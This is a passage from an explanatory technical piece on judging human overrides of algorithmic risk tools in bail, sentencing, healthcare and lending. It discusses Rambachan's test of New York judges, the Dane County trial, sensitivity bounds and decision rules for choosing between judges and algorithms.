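Rambachan also proves the converse. When the inequality holds, the analyst can imagine that the reviewer received a private tip to release or detain each person, and that people with a "detain" tip would have offended at the highest rate the bounds allow. Following the tips would then have been the best policy, so no stricter test is possible under these assumptions.

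Suppose a judge may use one threshold for defendants under 25 and another for older defendants, and that more lenient colleagues' cases limit the possible rates among the people the judge detained.

| Age | Earlier missed court dates | Share of released people who missed court | Highest possible share among detained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | None | 10% | 35% |
| Under 25 | Several | 30% | 60% |
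| 25 or over | None | 12% | 28% |
| 25 or over | Several | 40% | 70% |

The decisions about younger defendants pass because any threshold between 30% and 35% is consistent with them. The decisions about older defendants fail because the judge released people with a 40% risk, which requires a threshold of at least 40%, but detained people whose risk was at most 28%, which requires a threshold of at most 28%.

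Private information can't excuse the second set of decisions, because the 28% limit holds whatever the judge knew. Suppose the judge had detained 100 of the released older people with several missed dates, chosen at random, and released 100 of the detained older people with no missed dates. The jail would have held the same number of people, and the court could have expected at least 12 fewer missed dates.

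### Twenty-five judges in New York City

New York suited the test because judges there were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, and because a rota assigned cases almost at random. Of the arrests in the data, which run from November 2008 to November 2013, 758,027 led to a pretrial release decision. The main sample has 569,256 cases and 265 judges. Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases, who each decided at least 5,000. These judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 14.6% of those released failed to appear (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*).

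Even if each recorded fact had only two possible values, there would be 134,062 kinds of defendant, with about four cases each. Rambachan therefore trained a model on people other judges had released and used its predictions to sort defendants into ten bands of risk within each category of X₀. Combining records this way can't create a misranking, because an average of risks below a threshold is also below it, but it can hide mistakes within a band. The model was only moderately accurate. Given one released person who missed court and one who didn't, it ranked the first as riskier about 69% of the time.

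For each judge, the test compared the failure rate among released people in the five riskier bands with the highest possible rate among detained people in the five safer bands. These upper limits came from cases assigned to the most lenient fifth of judges. An earlier study of New York bail decisions, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, pooled the judges, which required assuming that they all had the same preferences and private information. Testing one judge at a time avoids this assumption.

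| Facts that may affect preferences | Judges who failed, out of 25 | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| Race | 12 | 6 |
| Race and age | 12 | 5 |
| Race and felony charge | 14 | 8 |

The correction matters because 25 separate tests at the 5% level could produce one or two false alarms even if no judge made mistakes. It keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The lowest corrected count is 5 of 25, which is the source of the finding that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about failure to appear. (Allowing felony charges to affect preferences gives judges more possible excuses than race alone, yet more of them failed. This is probably because the model and the risk bands change with each set of categories.)

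The published article's abstract also gives 20%, but refers to "misconduct risk" instead of failure to appear. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes "at least 32%" from the article, which matches the last row of the table. It also describes the 20% as a gain in accuracy from replacing judges with algorithms, but the 20% is a share of judges.

### Too little difference between low and high risk

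Among the judges who failed, the largest misranking was always in the two safest or two riskiest bands. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the six middle bands, every judge passed. The method partly explains this pattern, because a misranking is easiest to detect when the two groups differ greatly in risk. Passing in the middle bands means that private information could excuse the decisions there, but the judges may still have predicted badly.

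Rambachan also asked whether judges reacted too much or too little to the recorded facts. In the table of older defendants, the judge acts as if the threshold is between 40% and 70% for people with several missed dates and between 12% and 28% for people with none. If the true threshold is the same for both groups, the judge must be misjudging the difference in their risks. Let t_H and t_L be the apparent thresholds for the riskier and safer groups. Then

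[(1 − t_H)/t_H] ÷ [(1 − t_L)/t_L] = (believed odds ratio) / (true odds ratio),

where each odds ratio divides the riskier group's odds of missing court by the safer group's. A value below 1 means that the judge underreacts to the difference. Here it is between 0.06 and 0.58, so if the true odds were six times as high in the riskier group, the judge would be acting as if they were at most 3.5 times as high.

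Rambachan calculated this measure for the New York judges who failed, comparing the safest and riskiest bands. Whenever the data were informative, the whole 95% confidence interval was below 1. These judges treated the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were, perhaps because they paid too little attention to the records.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, distinguishes errors caused by irrelevant signals from errors in how judges turn information into predictions. Both can produce the same measured underreaction. A judge who decided every case by tossing a coin would appear to see no difference in risk between cases, even if she had read each record carefully and then ignored it.

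The mistakes affected a large part of some judges' work. When preferences could depend on race and age, an analyst would have to set aside kinds of case making up about 31% of the caseload to remove the misrankings of the median judge who failed the uncorrected test. When preferences could depend on race and felony charge, the figure was about 24%. Many individual decisions in those cases may still have been right.

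### Replacing some decisions or all of them

Rambachan then compared the judges with a computer rule that detains people whose predicted risk is above a chosen level. The welfare measure counts failures to appear and needless detentions, and the analysis varies the weight of a needless detention relative to a failure to appear (ℓ in the earlier notation).

For judges who failed the test, a rule that took over only the two safest and two riskiest bands never lowered worst-case welfare, whatever the value of ℓ, and sometimes raised it by up to 20%. A rule that took over every decision improved on these judges for most values of ℓ, but it brought no improvement, or lowered worst-case welfare by up to 25%, when ℓ was between 0.3 and 0.8, meaning that a failure to appear was between 1.25 and 3.3 times as bad as a needless detention. Taking over every decision could also do harm where judges had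 passed the test.

Full replacement corrects mistakes at the extremes and applies the policymaker's weighing of the two errors to every decision, but it discards the judges' private information. When ℓ was between 0.3 and 0.8, the rule released about as many people as the judges did, which suggests that their preferences were already close to the policymaker's. Changing their decisions in the middle bands would then bring less benefit, and Rambachan suggests that losing useful private information may explain the harm.

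The 20% and 25% estimates come from the 2022 version. The published abstract says that replacing judges where they make systematic mistakes "dominates the status quo" but gives no percentage. Courthouse News quotes the article as saying that full replacement "has ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective".

Both percentages compare two worst cases that Rambachan calculated separately. As in the earlier comparison of error counts, the two worst cases can rest on contradictory assumptions about the same people. A better worst case is useful to a cautious policymaker, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule would have done better than the judge.

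### Could the judges have had other reasons?

A judge can fail the test without misjudging risk if the analyst makes a wrong assumption about preferences. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances that the judge learns about in court. Suppose a defendant is the only carer for a disabled parent. He may be more likely to miss a hearing, and jailing him would also do unusual harm. A judge who released him to avoid that harm would not have misjudged the risk, but the test could count the decision towards a misranking because the model allows for any private information about risk but none about hardship.

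To explain the New York results this way, judges would have to tolerate more risk from defendants with the highest predicted risk than from those with the lowest. That's possible, though most people would expect the reverse. Some high-risk defendants may miss court because they are homeless or addicted, and a judge may think jail would be especially bad for them. Some low-risk defendants may face very serious charges, and a judge may detain them for reasons unrelated to their next court date. Allowing preferences to depend on whether the charge is a felony only partly accounts for this, since felonies vary greatly in seriousness.

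Judges may also have been trying to prevent new crimes. When Rambachan and Ludwig changed the outcome to any pretrial misconduct, including a new arrest, at least 64% of the judges failed the test. But a judge who followed the law and considered only court appearances could fail this version without misjudging anything, so the result doesn't show that the original estimate was too low. When they treated failure to appear, nonviolent crime and violent crime as separate outcomes, at least 20% failed. But the formula in the 2022 version adds the outcomes together with equal weight, so a judge who cared much more about violent crime might still fail without making a mistake.

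The limits on missing outcomes depend on judges receiving similar cases. Rambachan's checks supported this for the full sample and for every subgroup except young Black defendants. The differences in that subgroup were small, but they make the finding somewhat less secure for the people it concerns most. When preferences could depend on race and age, 75% of the judges who failed had their largest misranking among Black defendants. Rambachan and Ludwig also replaced the limits on missing outcomes with a direct assumption about how much riskier detained people could be than released ones, and a large fraction of judges still failed under a range of assumptions.

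The 20% figure is a lower bound for the 25 judges in the study. Wide limits on the missing outcomes, broad risk bands and the correction for multiple tests all make mistakes harder to detect, so some judges who passed may also have been making them. The figure isn't a lower bound for all judges, because the busiest 25 may differ from the other 240. In 2019, New York also changed its rules on when judges can set bail, so the results may not apply to decisions since then.

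### Applying the test to overrides

Rambachan built this algorithm from court records after the New York judges had made their decisions, so they had no predictions to override. The study compares the judges with an algorithm that might have replaced them, and doesn't estimate the value of any override. A judge who saw the predictions might have distinguished better between low and high risk, or might have rejected the predictions when they were most useful. Rambachan and Ludwig expect judges to remain the final deciders, and describe perfect compliance with the algorithm as a thought exercise.

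The mid-Atlantic court that Angelova and colleagues studied provides more direct evidence about overrides because its judges saw an algorithm's recommendations. But a judge who did worse than the algorithm on the measured outcome did not necessarily make a mistake that nothing could excuse. She might have had good information and been pursuing another goal.

An analyst can apply Rambachan's test to an override log if the facts behind the recommendation affect only the reviewer's view of risk. The analyst compares the offence rate in lenient overrides with the highest possible rate in strict overrides. In the example log, 25% of the people released by lenient overrides offended. The reviewer therefore fails if the analyst can show that m, the number of would-be offenders among the 600 strict overrides, is below 150 (25%). The lenient colleague's cases imply that m is between 400 and 540, so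 the reviewer passes easily.

Without the colleague, the answer depends on Λ. The highest rate the marginal sensitivity model allows among the 600 is 20% × Λ, which is below 25% for any Λ under 1.25. An analyst who assumed unconfoundedness would therefore conclude that the reviewer had made inexcusable mistakes, but only because that assumption rules out relevant private information.

Reluctance to contradict the algorithm can't excuse a misranking between the two kinds of override. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the extra penalty for contradicting the algorithm makes such a misranking less likely, because reviewers then make lenient overrides only when the risk is especially low and strict ones only when it is especially high.

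A reviewer can fail the test even though her overrides do more good than harm. If m were 120, her overrides together would be worth +40 when the two errors count equally. But she would have detained people with a 20% risk while releasing others with a 25% risk, so she could have prevented more offences with the same number of detentions. Conversely, the reviewer described earlier who set c at 2 has an excuse for every strict override, even though those overrides do net harm when the two errors count equally.

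## How wide are the bounds in real decision data?

In the example log, strict overrides make up 6% of cases, so the worst-case range for the value of the overrides is 12 percentage points wide. The same calculation gives a width of at most 15 points for a bail court in Wisconsin and 53 points for sentencing decisions in Pennsylvania.

### A randomized trial in Dane County

In September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues published their analysis of 1,891 first arrests from the Dane County trial. A computer scored every case with the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and nine facts about criminal history. A fixed formula then turned the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. From mid-2017 to 2019, the judge saw the result only in randomly selected cases.

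The judge can make two kinds of error. Cash bail is needless if the person would not have offended under a signature bond, and release on a signature bond is wrongful if the person then offends.

The trial shows exactly, apart from sampling error, whether giving judges the assessment improved their decisions, even though nobody knows how many people given cash bail would have behaved well under a signature bond. Because the trial assigned cases at random, the share of defendants who would have behaved well under a signature bond should be the same with and without the assessment. Each of these defendants got either a signature bond or needless cash bail, so if more of them got signature bonds when the judge saw the assessment, needless cash bail must have fallen by the same amount.

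Counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' slides from an April 2025 talk are enough to do this by hand. In the 943 cases without the assessment, 494 people (52.4%) got a signature bond and committed no new crime. In the 948 cases with it, 503 (53.1%) did. Showing the assessment therefore reduced needless cash bail by 0.7 points. Wrongful releases fell from 22.4% to 21.3%, so total errors fell by 1.7 points, allowing for rounding. By the same calculation, errors rose by 0.8 points for missed court dates and by 2.0 points for violent crime.

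None of these changes is statistically significant. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues report a standard error of 3.6 points in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, so chance alone could move the estimate by 7 points in either direction. The slides seem to use a slightly different version of the data, since they show new crimes in 28% of cases and the article shows 25%.

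### Why the trial only bounds the algorithm alone

The trial had no group of cases decided by the algorithm alone. The algorithm's performance depends partly on people who got cash bail although it recommended a signature bond, and we don't know how they would have behaved under a signature bond. There were 89 of them in the cases without the assessment (9.4%) and 70 in the cases with it (7.4%). If both errors count equally, the cases without the assessment give a range 19 points wide, which is twice 9.4%.

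The analyst can narrow this range by combining the two groups, much as she could combine a strict reviewer's cases with a lenient one's. This helps because the kinds of defendants who usually got cash bail in one group may have got signature bonds more often in the other. The range is then at most 15 points wide, and its width is the same whether the analyst compares the algorithm with judges who saw the assessment or with those who did not.

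The article covers only new crime, but the October 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues also covers missed court dates and violent crime. The table compares the algorithm alone with judges who did not see the assessment. "More" means the whole range is above zero, even after allowing for sampling error.

| Outcome | Needless cash bail under the algorithm | Wrongful releases under the algorithm | All errors under the algorithm | Judges do better if a needless cash bail is at least this many times as bad as a wrongful release |
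|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | More | Unclear | Unclear | 1.63 |
| New crime | More | Unclear | Unclear | 1.78 |
| New violent crime | More | Unclear | More | 0.35 |

The preprint's introduction also describes the difference in all errors as significant for missed court dates, but its results section doesn't. A threshold of 1.63 implies that the difference is unclear when the two kinds of error count equally.

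Both versions plot the ends of the ranges without printing them, but they can be estimated roughly from the counts. In the cases without the assessment, judges gave 195 people a signature bond against a recommendation of cash bail. At most 36 of them went on to commit a violent crime, because only 36 people with signature bonds did. The algorithm alone would therefore have prevented at most 36 violent crimes while imposing at least 159 needless cash bails. It would have avoided at most 89 other needless cash bails, and that many only if everyone in the unknown group was harmless. The algorithm alone would therefore have made at least 159 − 36 − 89 = 34 more errors than the judges in 943 cases, or 3.6 percentage points.

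For new crime of any kind, the answer depends on how many of the 195 offended. If 30% did, the same rate as among everyone with a signature bond, the algorithm's error rate would have been between 1 point lower and 18 points higher. Needless cash bail alone would have been between 5 and 15 points more common. The published ranges likewise exclude zero for needless cash bail but not for all errors.

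The new-crime results vary between groups. Among non-white defendants, the algorithm alone made significantly more errors in total than the judges. Among white defendants and among women, the comparison with judges is unclear at every cost ratio tested. The algorithm did not reliably beat the judges in any group at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a rule that gives everyone a signature bond. They found it better than the judges' decisions if a needless cash bail is more than about twice as bad as a wrongful release. Neither the cases where judges saw the assessment nor the cases where they didn't could support this finding alone, because everyone who got cash bail might have offended without it. The finding therefore relies entirely on combining the two groups, which helps only if judges treated similar defendants quite differently with and without the assessment.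 Such differences are hard to distinguish from chance with 1,891 cases and many recorded facts about each.

The researchers then looked for cases in which judges should follow the recommendation, choosing the rule with the best worst-case result. Under this rule, judges would follow the recommendation only for defendants with high scores and a warning of violence. The guaranteed improvement was only 0.4 points.

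They also compared the judges with a language model, Llama 3, which received the same facts as the assessment and chose between cash bail and release. It imposed far more needless cash bail than the judges, overall and in every subgroup. But they prompted it to set cash bail if the risks were "too high" without saying how high that was, so the excess may come from a low threshold rather than poor predictions. Llama 3 is also weak evidence about what current models would do, because Meta released it in 2024.

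All these results are provisional. The article uses about 40% of the trial's cases, and the notes accompanying the data, *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, warn readers "not to draw substantive conclusions" from them.

### Sentencing in Pennsylvania

The supplement applies the same method to 3,521 sentencing decisions in Pennsylvania, where the outcome is a new arrest within three years. The judges never saw the risk tool, which researchers built for a later experiment, so the analyst has no second group of cases to combine with the first. Judges incarcerated 941 people (27%) for whom the tool predicted no arrest and released 420 (12%) for whom it predicted one.

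Every range in this study includes zero. For the total number of errors, this follows from the counts alone. Whether the judges were right or wrong about all 420 people they released against the tool's prediction, their decisions about the 941 could have cancelled the gain or loss. The researchers also compared the judges with online workers who predicted new arrests with and without the tool, and those ranges were equally inconclusive.

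### Enrolling patients in a care programme

Guerdan and colleagues studied a programme that gives extra care to high-risk patients. Doctors saw a risk score before making their own decisions, so comparing those decisions with the score alone is close to asking what the doctors' overrides were worth. The data are about 48,000 synthetic patient records with the same averages and correlations as the real ones.

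Doctors enrolled only about 1% of patients, so almost every outcome under enrolment was missing, and the ranges were too wide to be useful without strong assumptions. The researchers kept all 452 enrolled patients and a random 2,000 of the others, which raised the enrolment rate to 18%. They set Λ to 1.2. Dropping unenrolled patients at random multiplies everyone's odds of enrolment by the same factor, so it leaves Λ unchanged. But the results describe a programme that enrols a far larger share of its patients than the real one did.

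The main measure was the share of patients left out who did not need the programme. When the researchers compared the two policies directly, the whole range for the difference was below zero for every subgroup except White patients under 65. In the other subgroups, the patients left out by the score alone would therefore include a larger share who needed the programme. When the researchers used the same data and value of Λ but evaluated each policy separately and subtracted the results, the range included zero for every group except patients aged 65 and over.

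They also varied how heavily each error counts. If turning away a sick patient is ten times as bad as enrolling a healthy one, direct comparison again shows that the score alone does worse than the doctors.

These conclusions depend heavily on Λ. If 40% of one kind of enrolled patient needed the programme, setting Λ to 1.2 assumes that between 33% and 48% of similar patients who were not enrolled needed it. Doctors who talk to patients and pick one in a hundred may well know enough to make the true difference larger than that. Guerdan and colleagues say that the analysis is not a conclusive assessment of the real programme.

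In a simulation, directly comparing the share of true cases that each policy selects gave a range that excluded zero up to a Λ of 2.3. Scoring the policies separately did so only up to 1.4. An analyst who scores policies separately could therefore judge a finding fragile when a direct comparison would support it.

### Personal loans in Australia

Rambachan and colleagues used Australian loan data to measure the accuracy of a credit score rather than the value of overrides, but their data have the same gap. They built several risk scores under different assumptions about applicants without a loan and found sizeable differences in which applicants were rated as low or high risk.

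An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two-thirds of one kind of applicant get a loan, and 5% of those funded default. Of a second kind, 95% get a loan, and 5.5% of those funded default. If unfunded applicants are no riskier than funded ones with the same record, the first kind is safer. But if unfunded applicants could be up to 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones, the predicted default rate could reach 6.2% for the first kind and only 5.7% for the second. A cautious bank that used the highest possible rate would therefore rank the second kind as safer.

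The 24% gap in the score's error between lower-income and higher-income applicants has the same uncertainty and could disappear at the breakdown value of 1.69.

The next table collects the results. Differences in errors are in percentage points of all cases.

| Application | Design | Assumption about private information | Result | Does the range exclude zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County: showing judges the assessment, new crime | Randomized display | None | 1.7 points fewer errors, with a 95% interval from 8.8 fewer to 5.3 more | No |
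| Dane County: algorithm alone against judges, violent crime | Randomized display | None | At least 3.6 points more errors under the algorithm | Yes |
| Dane County: algorithm alone against judges, new crime | Randomized display | None | 1 point fewer to 18 points more errors, if 30% of the 195 offended | No |
| Pennsylvania: risk tool against judges | Past decisions | None | Range 53 points wide | No |
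| Care programme: score alone against doctors | Past decisions, resampled | Λ = 1.2 | A smaller share of those left out did not need the programme | Yes, except for White patients under 65 |
| Australian loans: score's error in two income groups | Past decisions | Unfunded applicants 1 to r times as likely to default | Error 24% larger for lower incomes at r = 1 | Yes, if r is below 1.69 |

### What makes the bounds wide or narrow?

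The total override rate can be misleading about the width of worst-case bounds. Dane County judges who did not see the assessment departed from it in 30% of cases, but only the 9.4% in which they were stricter add to the width. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, strict overrides were about 10% of cases, so the bounds are about 21 points wide before any use of random assignment.

The base rate, meaning how common the outcome is among people the reviewer released, does not affect the width of worst-case bounds, but it can determine whether they include zero. Violent crime is rare, so nearly all the Dane County judges' lenient overrides were correct by that measure. The lower bound therefore stays above zero even if all 89 unknown cases are counted against the judges.

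Once the analyst sets Λ, the width also depends on the base rate. The bounds are narrower when the offence rate is low, because multiplying a small rate changes it by only a few percentage points. The table gives the width, in percentage points, if strict overrides are 10% of cases and both errors count equally.

| Offence rate among similar released people | Λ = 1.2 | Λ = 2 | Λ = 5 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
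| 5% | 0.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 10 | 16 | 20 |

A narrow range for a rare outcome is therefore not evidence that an analyst knows much about the reviewers.

The relative weight given to the two errors changes both the width and the position of the range. In Dane County, counting a needless cash bail as 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release raises the maximum width from 15 to 21 points, in units of one wrongful release. Yet this is the ratio at which the judges' advantage on new crime becomes clear, because the heavier weight falls on the algorithm's most frequent error and moves the whole range away from zero faster than it widens.

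### When decisions repeat

A hospital may decide every day whether to continue a treatment, and a court may review bail at several hearings. Guerdan and colleagues cite *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, by Namkoong and colleagues, which extends Rosenbaum's model to such sequences. The paper finds that even a little private information at every step can badly bias the standard estimates, but if private information affects only one step, the bounds can still be narrow enough to choose between policies.

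The difference comes from multiplication. Suppose an algorithm recommends a treatment on each of five days, and 20% of the patients whose doctors followed it every day had a bad outcome. The analyst wants to know what the percentage would have been if all the doctors had followed it every day. Suppose also that on any one day, doctors may take the patients they consider riskiest, or safest, off the recommended course, so that the risk among patients before that day's decision could be anywhere from 1/1.2 to 1.2 times the risk among those who stay on the course.

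If this can happen on only one day, the answer lies between 16.7% and 24%. If it can happen on all five, the factor grows to 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and the answer lies between 8% and 50%. This second range is nearly six times as wide, although the limit for each day is the same.

Worst-case bounds also widen, because fewer patients are treated as recommended for the whole course. If doctors follow the recommendation in 90% of cases each day, only 59% of patients are treated as recommended on all five days. The range for the rate of bad outcomes widens from 10 to 41 percentage points.

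An analyst with a sequence of decisions should therefore ask at which steps the reviewer could have learned something new. A doctor who sees a patient every morning has many chances to use private information, while one who examines the patient on admission and then follows a written protocol has one main chance.

### Confidence intervals for a range

All these ranges are estimated from samples, so their ends are uncertain too. Ben-Michael and colleagues account for this with a method Imbens and Manski proposed in 2004, which subtracts a margin from the estimated lower end and adds one to the estimated upper end. For a 95% interval, each margin is 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

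The smaller margin works because the true value is a single number, so it can't be near both ends of a wide range. If it is at the lower end, the interval can realistically miss it only by starting too high, so the analyst can allow the full 5% chance of error there. The same argument applies at the upper end, and the interval is even less likely to miss a true value in the middle.

In the example log, the worst-case range runs from −200 to +1,000, and each end has a standard error of about 37. The Imbens–Manski interval, which contains the true value of the overrides in at least 95% of samples, runs from about −260 to +1,060. An analyst who wants to cover the whole range in at least 95% of samples can extend each end by 1.96 standard errors, which gives about −270 to +1,070.

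When the range is narrow, 1.645 is too small, because the interval could miss the true value on either side. Imbens and Manski's solution is to choose the multiplier c so that

Φ(c + w/s) − Φ(−c) = 0.95,

where w is the estimated width of the range, s is the larger of the two standard errors, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If w is zero, the data give a single value and c is 1.96, as in an ordinary confidence interval. If w equals one standard error, c is already down to 1.68. For most override logs the range is many standard errors wide, and 1.645 is accurate.

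In Dane County, sampling error widens the bounds for the algorithm alone by roughly 3 points at each end, so most of the uncertainty would remain in a much bigger trial. More cases would greatly reduce the uncertainty about the effect of showing the assessment, because all of it comes from sampling error. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that a trial with 2,000 cases has a 30% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the error rate, and one with 5,000 cases has a 62% chance.

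## What should be done when the bounds do not settle the question?

A court whose bounds include zero still has to decide whether its reviewer may make strict overrides next year. In the example log at Λ = 3, between 40 and 360 of the 600 people the reviewer detained would have offended, so her strict overrides were worth between −520 and +120. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and they can lead to opposite decisions.

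### Three decision rules

The court could keep its current practice unless a change would be better even in the worst case. If it now allows strict overrides, it would keep them under this rule, because stopping them could gain up to 520 but could lose up to 120.

It could instead choose the option with the best worst outcome, a rule economists call maximin. Or it could minimise the largest regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the better of the two would have been. The table shows the number of errors among the 600 people at each end of the range.

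| | Errors if 40 would have offended | Errors if 360 would have offended | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep strict overrides | 560 | 240 | 560 | 520 |
| Stop strict overrides | 40 | 360 | 360 | 120 |

Both rules favor stopping the overrides. The worst outcome is 360 errors without them and 560 with them. Stopping them could lead to up to 120 more errors than keeping them, while keeping them could lead to up to 520 more than stopping them.

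Maximin and minimax regret can disagree when one error is worse than the other. If an offence is 1.8 times as bad as a needless detention, stopping the overrides could do as much harm as 648 needless detentions, and keeping them could do as much as 560, so maximin favours keeping them. But in the case where stopping does harm equal to 648 detentions, keeping them would do harm equal to 240, so the largest regret from stopping is 408. The largest regret from keeping them is 488, so minimax regret still favours stopping them.

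With two options, the minimax-regret choice depends only on whether the midpoint of the range is above or below zero. Here the midpoint is −200, again with equal weights. In this log it is negative at every finite Λ, so under this rule the court would stop strict overrides however much private information it allowed for. If the court also had the lenient colleague's cases, the value would be between +200 and +480, and the court would keep the overrides under all three rules.

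Jin and colleagues show that a decision-maker who can randomise can reduce the largest regret further. In the example, the court would let each strict override stand with probability 120/640, or about 19%, which would lower the largest regret from 120 to 97.5. Deciding by lottery who goes to jail is hard to defend, but about 490 of the 600 people would be released, and the court could then observe how they behave.

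### How the baseline can decide the answer

Suppose a second court has the same evidence but currently follows the algorithm whenever it recommends release, and its reviewer asks for the power to detain in those cases. Granting that power could lose 520, so the court would refuse if it changes its practice only when the change is better in the worst case. Both courts apply this rule to the same evidence, but one allows strict overrides and the other forbids them.

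One reason to favour an existing practice is that changing it costs money, and another is that people can often see how well it has worked. In the hospital example, 1,190 of the 1,400 patients whose doctors overrode the algorithm had a good year. At Λ = 1.5, following the algorithm would have given between 980 and 1,213 good years. Under maximin, the hospital would keep the doctors' overrides because their known result of 1,190 is better than the algorithm's worst case of 980. A bail court has less reason to favour its current practice, because it can't see how many of its detentions were needless.

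The best decision also depends on whether the court can treat lenient and strict overrides separately. At Λ = 3, all the overrides together are worth between −120 and +520, so a court that had to accept or reject them all would minimise its largest possible regret by accepting them. A court that could separate them would keep the lenient overrides, which have a certain gain of 400, and stop the strict ones.

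In Jin and colleagues' job-training data, different baselines and decision rules gave very different answers. With no training as the baseline and Λ at 1.5 or more, a rule that required an improvement in the worst case assigned almost nobody to training. When applicants could also be left to choose for themselves, a maximin rule left 98.5% of them to do so at Λ = 1.5. It overruled a decision to stay out only if training would help such applicants even in the worst case. A minimax-regret rule assigned about 96% to training, but it used bounds from the random assignment of eligibility instead of a limit on Λ. An organisation should therefore choose its baseline and decision rule before it sees the range, and explain its choice.

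### Applying a rule to each kind of case

A court doesn't have to treat all strict overrides alike. Suppose again that the clerk had recorded a fact that divides the released people into two groups, with offence rates of 68% and 4%, and that the reviewer detained 150 people from the first group and 450 from the second.

| Offence rate among similar released people | People detained | Value of detaining them at Λ = 3 |
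|---|---|---|
| 68% | 150 | −82 to +118 |
| 4% | 450 | −438 to −342 |

All three rules now agree, even if the baseline is to allow overrides. The court should let the reviewer detain people in the first group and stop her from detaining people in the second, which would gain at least 342. The range for the whole caseload included zero only because it combined a group with an uncertain result and a group with a clear one.

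Real logs contain too many kinds of case to check by hand. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) presents a method that searches for a good rule under the marginal sensitivity model. For each candidate rule, the method finds the weights within the limit Λ that make the rule look worst compared with a baseline. It then adjusts the rule to improve that worst case, and repeats. If the baseline is one of the candidates, the search can fall back on it, so the chosen rule does no worse than the baseline as long as Λ is large enough, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the log grows.

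Kallus and Zhou point out that the baseline affects which rule their method chooses when reviewers have private information. The worst-case weights then depend on where the candidate and the baseline disagree, so a different baseline can change how the candidates rank. Under unconfoundedness, the ranking stays the same because the method subtracts the same baseline result from every candidate's result.

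Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone replacement therapy. An observational study had suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers stopped the hormone arm of a parallel randomized trial early because the disease became dangerously common. Kallus and Zhou learned treatment rules from the records of 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure, adjusted by an invented bonus for the therapy's other benefits. Across a range of bonuses, their method could improve on the baseline, while rules that assumed no unmeasured confounding did harm. This test is more persuasive than a simulation because the confounding was real, but the size of the improvement depends on the invented bonus.

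In a simulation by Jin and colleagues with a true Λ of about 4.5, Kallus and Zhou's rule, which relies on looser bounds, stopped assigning treatment at a much lower assumed Λ than rules with sharp bounds did. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also reports that its sharper estimator did best in simulations as confounding increased. In Jin and colleagues' results, requiring an improvement over no treatment worked better than maximin when the assumed Λ was below the true one, and worse when it was above.

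Ben-Michael and colleagues apply the same idea to when a judge should follow an algorithm. They take the judge's own decisions as the baseline and follow the algorithm only if it would make fewer errors even in the worst case. In the Dane County trial, very few cases met this condition. They mention minimax regret as an alternative but leave it for later work. If the algorithm were the baseline, the judge's decisions would have to be shown to be better, and the court would follow the algorithm wherever the range included zero.

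Deciding when to show a judge the recommendation is easier, because a trial that randomly withholds it can measure the effect. In Dane County, the best rule for when to show it lowered the error rate by an estimated 1 percentage point. That rule also showed the recommendation only for defendants with high risk scores and a warning of violence.

### Dividing cases between people and an algorithm

Gao and Yin developed a method that jointly learns which cases to send to a person and what the algorithm should do with the rest. It accounts for the cost of the person's time and uses the marginal sensitivity model to calculate the algorithm's worst-case result.

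In their earlier example, where the standard estimate wrongly favoured the algorithm, the human used private information strongly enough to require a Λ of 4. At that limit, the algorithm in the worst case reduces harm by 1.0 units, less than the human's 1.2, so the method keeps the human.

If Λ is large enough and the system's worst-case comparisons with people alone and with a baseline algorithm are both favourable, it is sure to do at least as well as either, apart from sampling error. An extended version assigns cases to particular reviewers and lets Λ differ between them. This could help a court with a few unusually perceptive judges, provided it has enough cases to identify them.

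Gao and Yin tested the method on home-equity loans and stroke treatment, with three simulated reviewers in each. Two had almost no private information and the third had a Λ of about 2.7. The extended version did best when the assumed values of Λ were right, and still improved on the baseline when they were too high. Gao and Yin also tested the method on sentences that five real people had labelled as scientific or not, deleting some of the results to create confounding. The method again did best over a wide range of Λ.

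These tests don't show how well the method would work with reviewers who have real private information, because the researchers created the confounding themselves. The method also requires data on how well people have done on the cases it might send them. A lender can usually count the profit or loss from each decision, but a bail court can't count needless detentions, so the reviewer's performance would also be a range. The method would then have to compare two ranges without making contradictory assumptions about the same defendants.

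### What should the log record?

Better records can narrow the range before anyone has to choose a decision rule, and records of later outcomes help most directly. Many defendants leave jail before their case ends, perhaps after paying bail or after a second hearing. Suppose 150 of the 600 did so, and 45 of them then offended. If their behaviour after leaving jail matches how they would have behaved if released at once, their detentions were worth −60. The other 450 are worth anything from −450 to +450, so the worst-case range for strict overrides narrows from 1,200 to 900. The match will be imperfect because jail may have changed these people and they had less time in which to offend, so a log should record the release date as well as the outcome.

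Recording the reviewer's reasons can add her private information to the log, but only if she records the same facts about people she releases. In the earlier example, she detained 180 of the 210 people who had threatened a victim. If she explains only her overrides, the log will identify those 180 people but contain no outcomes for them. If the clerk records threats in every case, the analyst can also look at the 30 people she released despite a threat. Suppose 24 of them offended, compared with 1,256 of the 6,370 released people who had made no threat. If nothing else influenced her, the standard estimate of m rises from 120 to about 227. Because the sample has only 30 people, sampling error could move that estimate by about 26 in either direction, but it no longer depends on assuming that people who made threats are like everyone else.

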